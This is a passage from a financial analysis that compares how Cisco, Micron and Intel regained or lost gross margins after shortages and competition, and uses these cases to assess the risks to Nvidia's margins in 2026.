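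The H20 charge shows that Nvidia can absorb a multibillion-dollar mistake when other customers are waiting for its chips. It is much weaker evidence of how Nvidia would fare if most customers cut their orders at once, because the company would then have fewer uses for the leftover parts.

### When the price itself falls

Micron's margin fell mainly because memory got cheaper. Its revenue fell 23% between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2019, while its cost of goods sold rose 2%. A large write-down would have raised that cost much more. Micron was probably making at least as much memory as before and selling it for far less.

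Quarterly figures from Micron (2019) fit that explanation. Revenue rose from $4.79 billion to $4.87 billion between the May and August quarters of 2019, but gross margin fell from 38.2% to 28.6%. Micron expected a margin of about 25.5% the following quarter.

This roughly matches what the Kreps and Scheinkman model predicts when sellers of similar goods are no longer short of capacity. Micron's customers could buy much the same memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so Micron couldn't charge more. The value of its factories and equipment had also grown by 45% in two years, and much of that investment began during the shortage. Micron's accounts don't separate the effects of new supply and weaker demand, since both lower the price.

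SEMI (2018), a chip industry association, gave some warning when it reported that an index it calculated from memory inventories had been falling since late 2017. Memory sales had slowed or stagnated after four quarters of similar declines in 2010 and 2014. But Micron's margin was still rising, from 58% in the quarter to March 2018, according to figures in a Micron filing, to 61% in August. A company's margin can therefore be at its highest after the market has begun to turn.

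Cisco could write off its surplus parts once and keep selling equipment at nearly the same markup, while Micron had to wait for the market price to rise. Micron's *Fiscal 2021 marks record year for mobile, auto and industrial markets* (2021) gives a margin of 47.3% for the last quarter of fiscal 2021, still almost 14 percentage points below the peak three years earlier.

### When rivals catch up

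Intel earned high margins on server processors for years without relying on a general shortage. It reported an operating margin of about 50% for its data-center group in both 2014 and 2018. The gross margin was higher, because operating margin also subtracts research and sales expenses. Intel had the most advanced factories, and most server software ran on its type of processor. AMD's processors could run the same software, but for much of the 2010s they weren't good enough to win many server customers.

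AMD returned with a competitive server chip in 2017 and moved production to one of TSMC's newer processes in 2019. Intel's next manufacturing process was years late, and its main server chip on that process didn't arrive until 2021. Meanwhile, Amazon had begun renting out servers with its own Graviton processors.

Intel's data-center operating margin fell from 34% in the last quarter of 2020 to 24% a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Q4 2021* attributes the fall to competition from AMD, which forced Intel to adjust its prices, and to the lower profitability of the new manufacturing process. Average selling prices rose by 4%, according to the same article, so higher costs probably reduced the margin more than price cuts did.

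Intel's data-center revenue was $25.8 billion in 2021, only 1% less than in 2020, according to AnandTech's *Intel Reports Q4 2021 and FY 2021 Earnings*, so demand hadn't collapsed. In the last quarter of 2021, Intel shipped 53% more to businesses and governments but 5% less to the big cloud companies. Those companies were best able to test AMD's chips or design their own, although they may also have been using up processors they had bought earlier.

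The decline then spread to the company's overall results. Intel (2022) reported a gross margin of 50.4% for the first quarter of 2022, down from 55.2% a year earlier. By 2024 the margin had fallen to about 33%, partly because of charges on factory equipment.

AMD released a competitive chip in 2017, but Intel's data-center margin was still about 50% the following year because buyers needed time to test the alternative, and AMD needed time to win their trust and make enough chips. Nvidia's margin has stayed steady while AMD and custom chips have improved, but given Intel's experience, this is weak evidence that the margin will hold.

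### What made the difference

Cisco and Nvidia regained their margins because many customers still preferred their products to the alternatives. Their main losses came from writing off surplus parts, which didn't reduce the price of the next product. Micron's memory differed little from its rivals', and Intel lost much of its advantage.

Falling demand affected how quickly margins dropped more than whether they recovered. Demand collapsed for Cisco and for Nvidia's gaming chips, but both margins recovered. Intel's margin kept falling even though demand held up. New capacity mattered most for Micron because its rivals' factories could make a close substitute. Extra components from suppliers didn't give Cisco's customers another router they liked as much.

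Nvidia was also lucky to have the right product when the AI boom began. Without that boom, its margin might have stayed in the mid-60s.

### How Nvidia in 2026 compares

Nvidia's situation most resembles Cisco's, and its own in 2022, on the supply side, because it has again ordered parts far ahead during a shortage. A write-off equal to 9.2% of sales, as at Cisco, would be about $68 billion on Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue forecast, or about 18% of the $390 billion it had committed to buy as of October. If Nvidia still met the forecast, a write-off of that size would lower its gross margin from 72.5% to about 63%.

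When gaming shrank in 2022, Nvidia had a second large business, data centers, that could grow. Data centers now bring in 93% of its revenue, so no other part of the company could replace a large loss of AI sales.

Nvidia's customers, like Cisco's in 2000, are buying mostly to expand. Suppose they own 100 units of computing and plan to have 150 next year, but find that they need only 125. Their orders, not counting replacements, fall from 50 to 25, even though their use of computing grows by a quarter. Internet traffic kept growing after 2001, but network operators already had more capacity than they needed. Nvidia's sales could therefore slump even if inference grows strongly.

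Nvidia also supports its customers financially, as Cisco did, and its guarantees are much larger relative to its sales than Cisco's loan commitments were. But profitable hyperscalers buy more than half of Nvidia's data-center products. They can keep paying for what they have ordered, though they can also decide to order less.

Micron's history is a better guide to Nvidia's memory suppliers than to Nvidia itself, because Nvidia's systems differ from AMD's in software, networking and performance. That history would become more relevant to Nvidia if buyers cared only about the cost per token and several kinds of chip could produce tokens at the same cost.

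Intel is the closest comparison for competition, since Nvidia's largest customers are also developing their own chips and helping AMD improve. But Intel depended on its own factories, and when they fell behind, its processors got worse relative to AMD's and cost more to make. Nvidia uses TSMC, as AMD does, so a problem at TSMC would probably hurt both. Nvidia also releases a new system every year, which gives it more chances to correct a weak product but also lets customers reconsider their supplier more often.

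None of these companies faced all four of the problems that Nvidia could face at once: falling demand, surplus parts, losses on customer financing and much better alternatives for its largest buyers. If all four happened together, Nvidia might lose more of its margin than Cisco did and take longer to regain it.

Past shortages don't show how likely margins are to recover. Of the four main cases, two companies regained their margins within about two years and two didn't. Even if these were random draws from a large set of similar episodes, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of recovery would run from about 7% to 93%. They aren't random, because all four companies are famous survivors with detailed accounts. Nortel and Lucent also sold network equipment on credit during the internet boom, and neither survived as an independent company.
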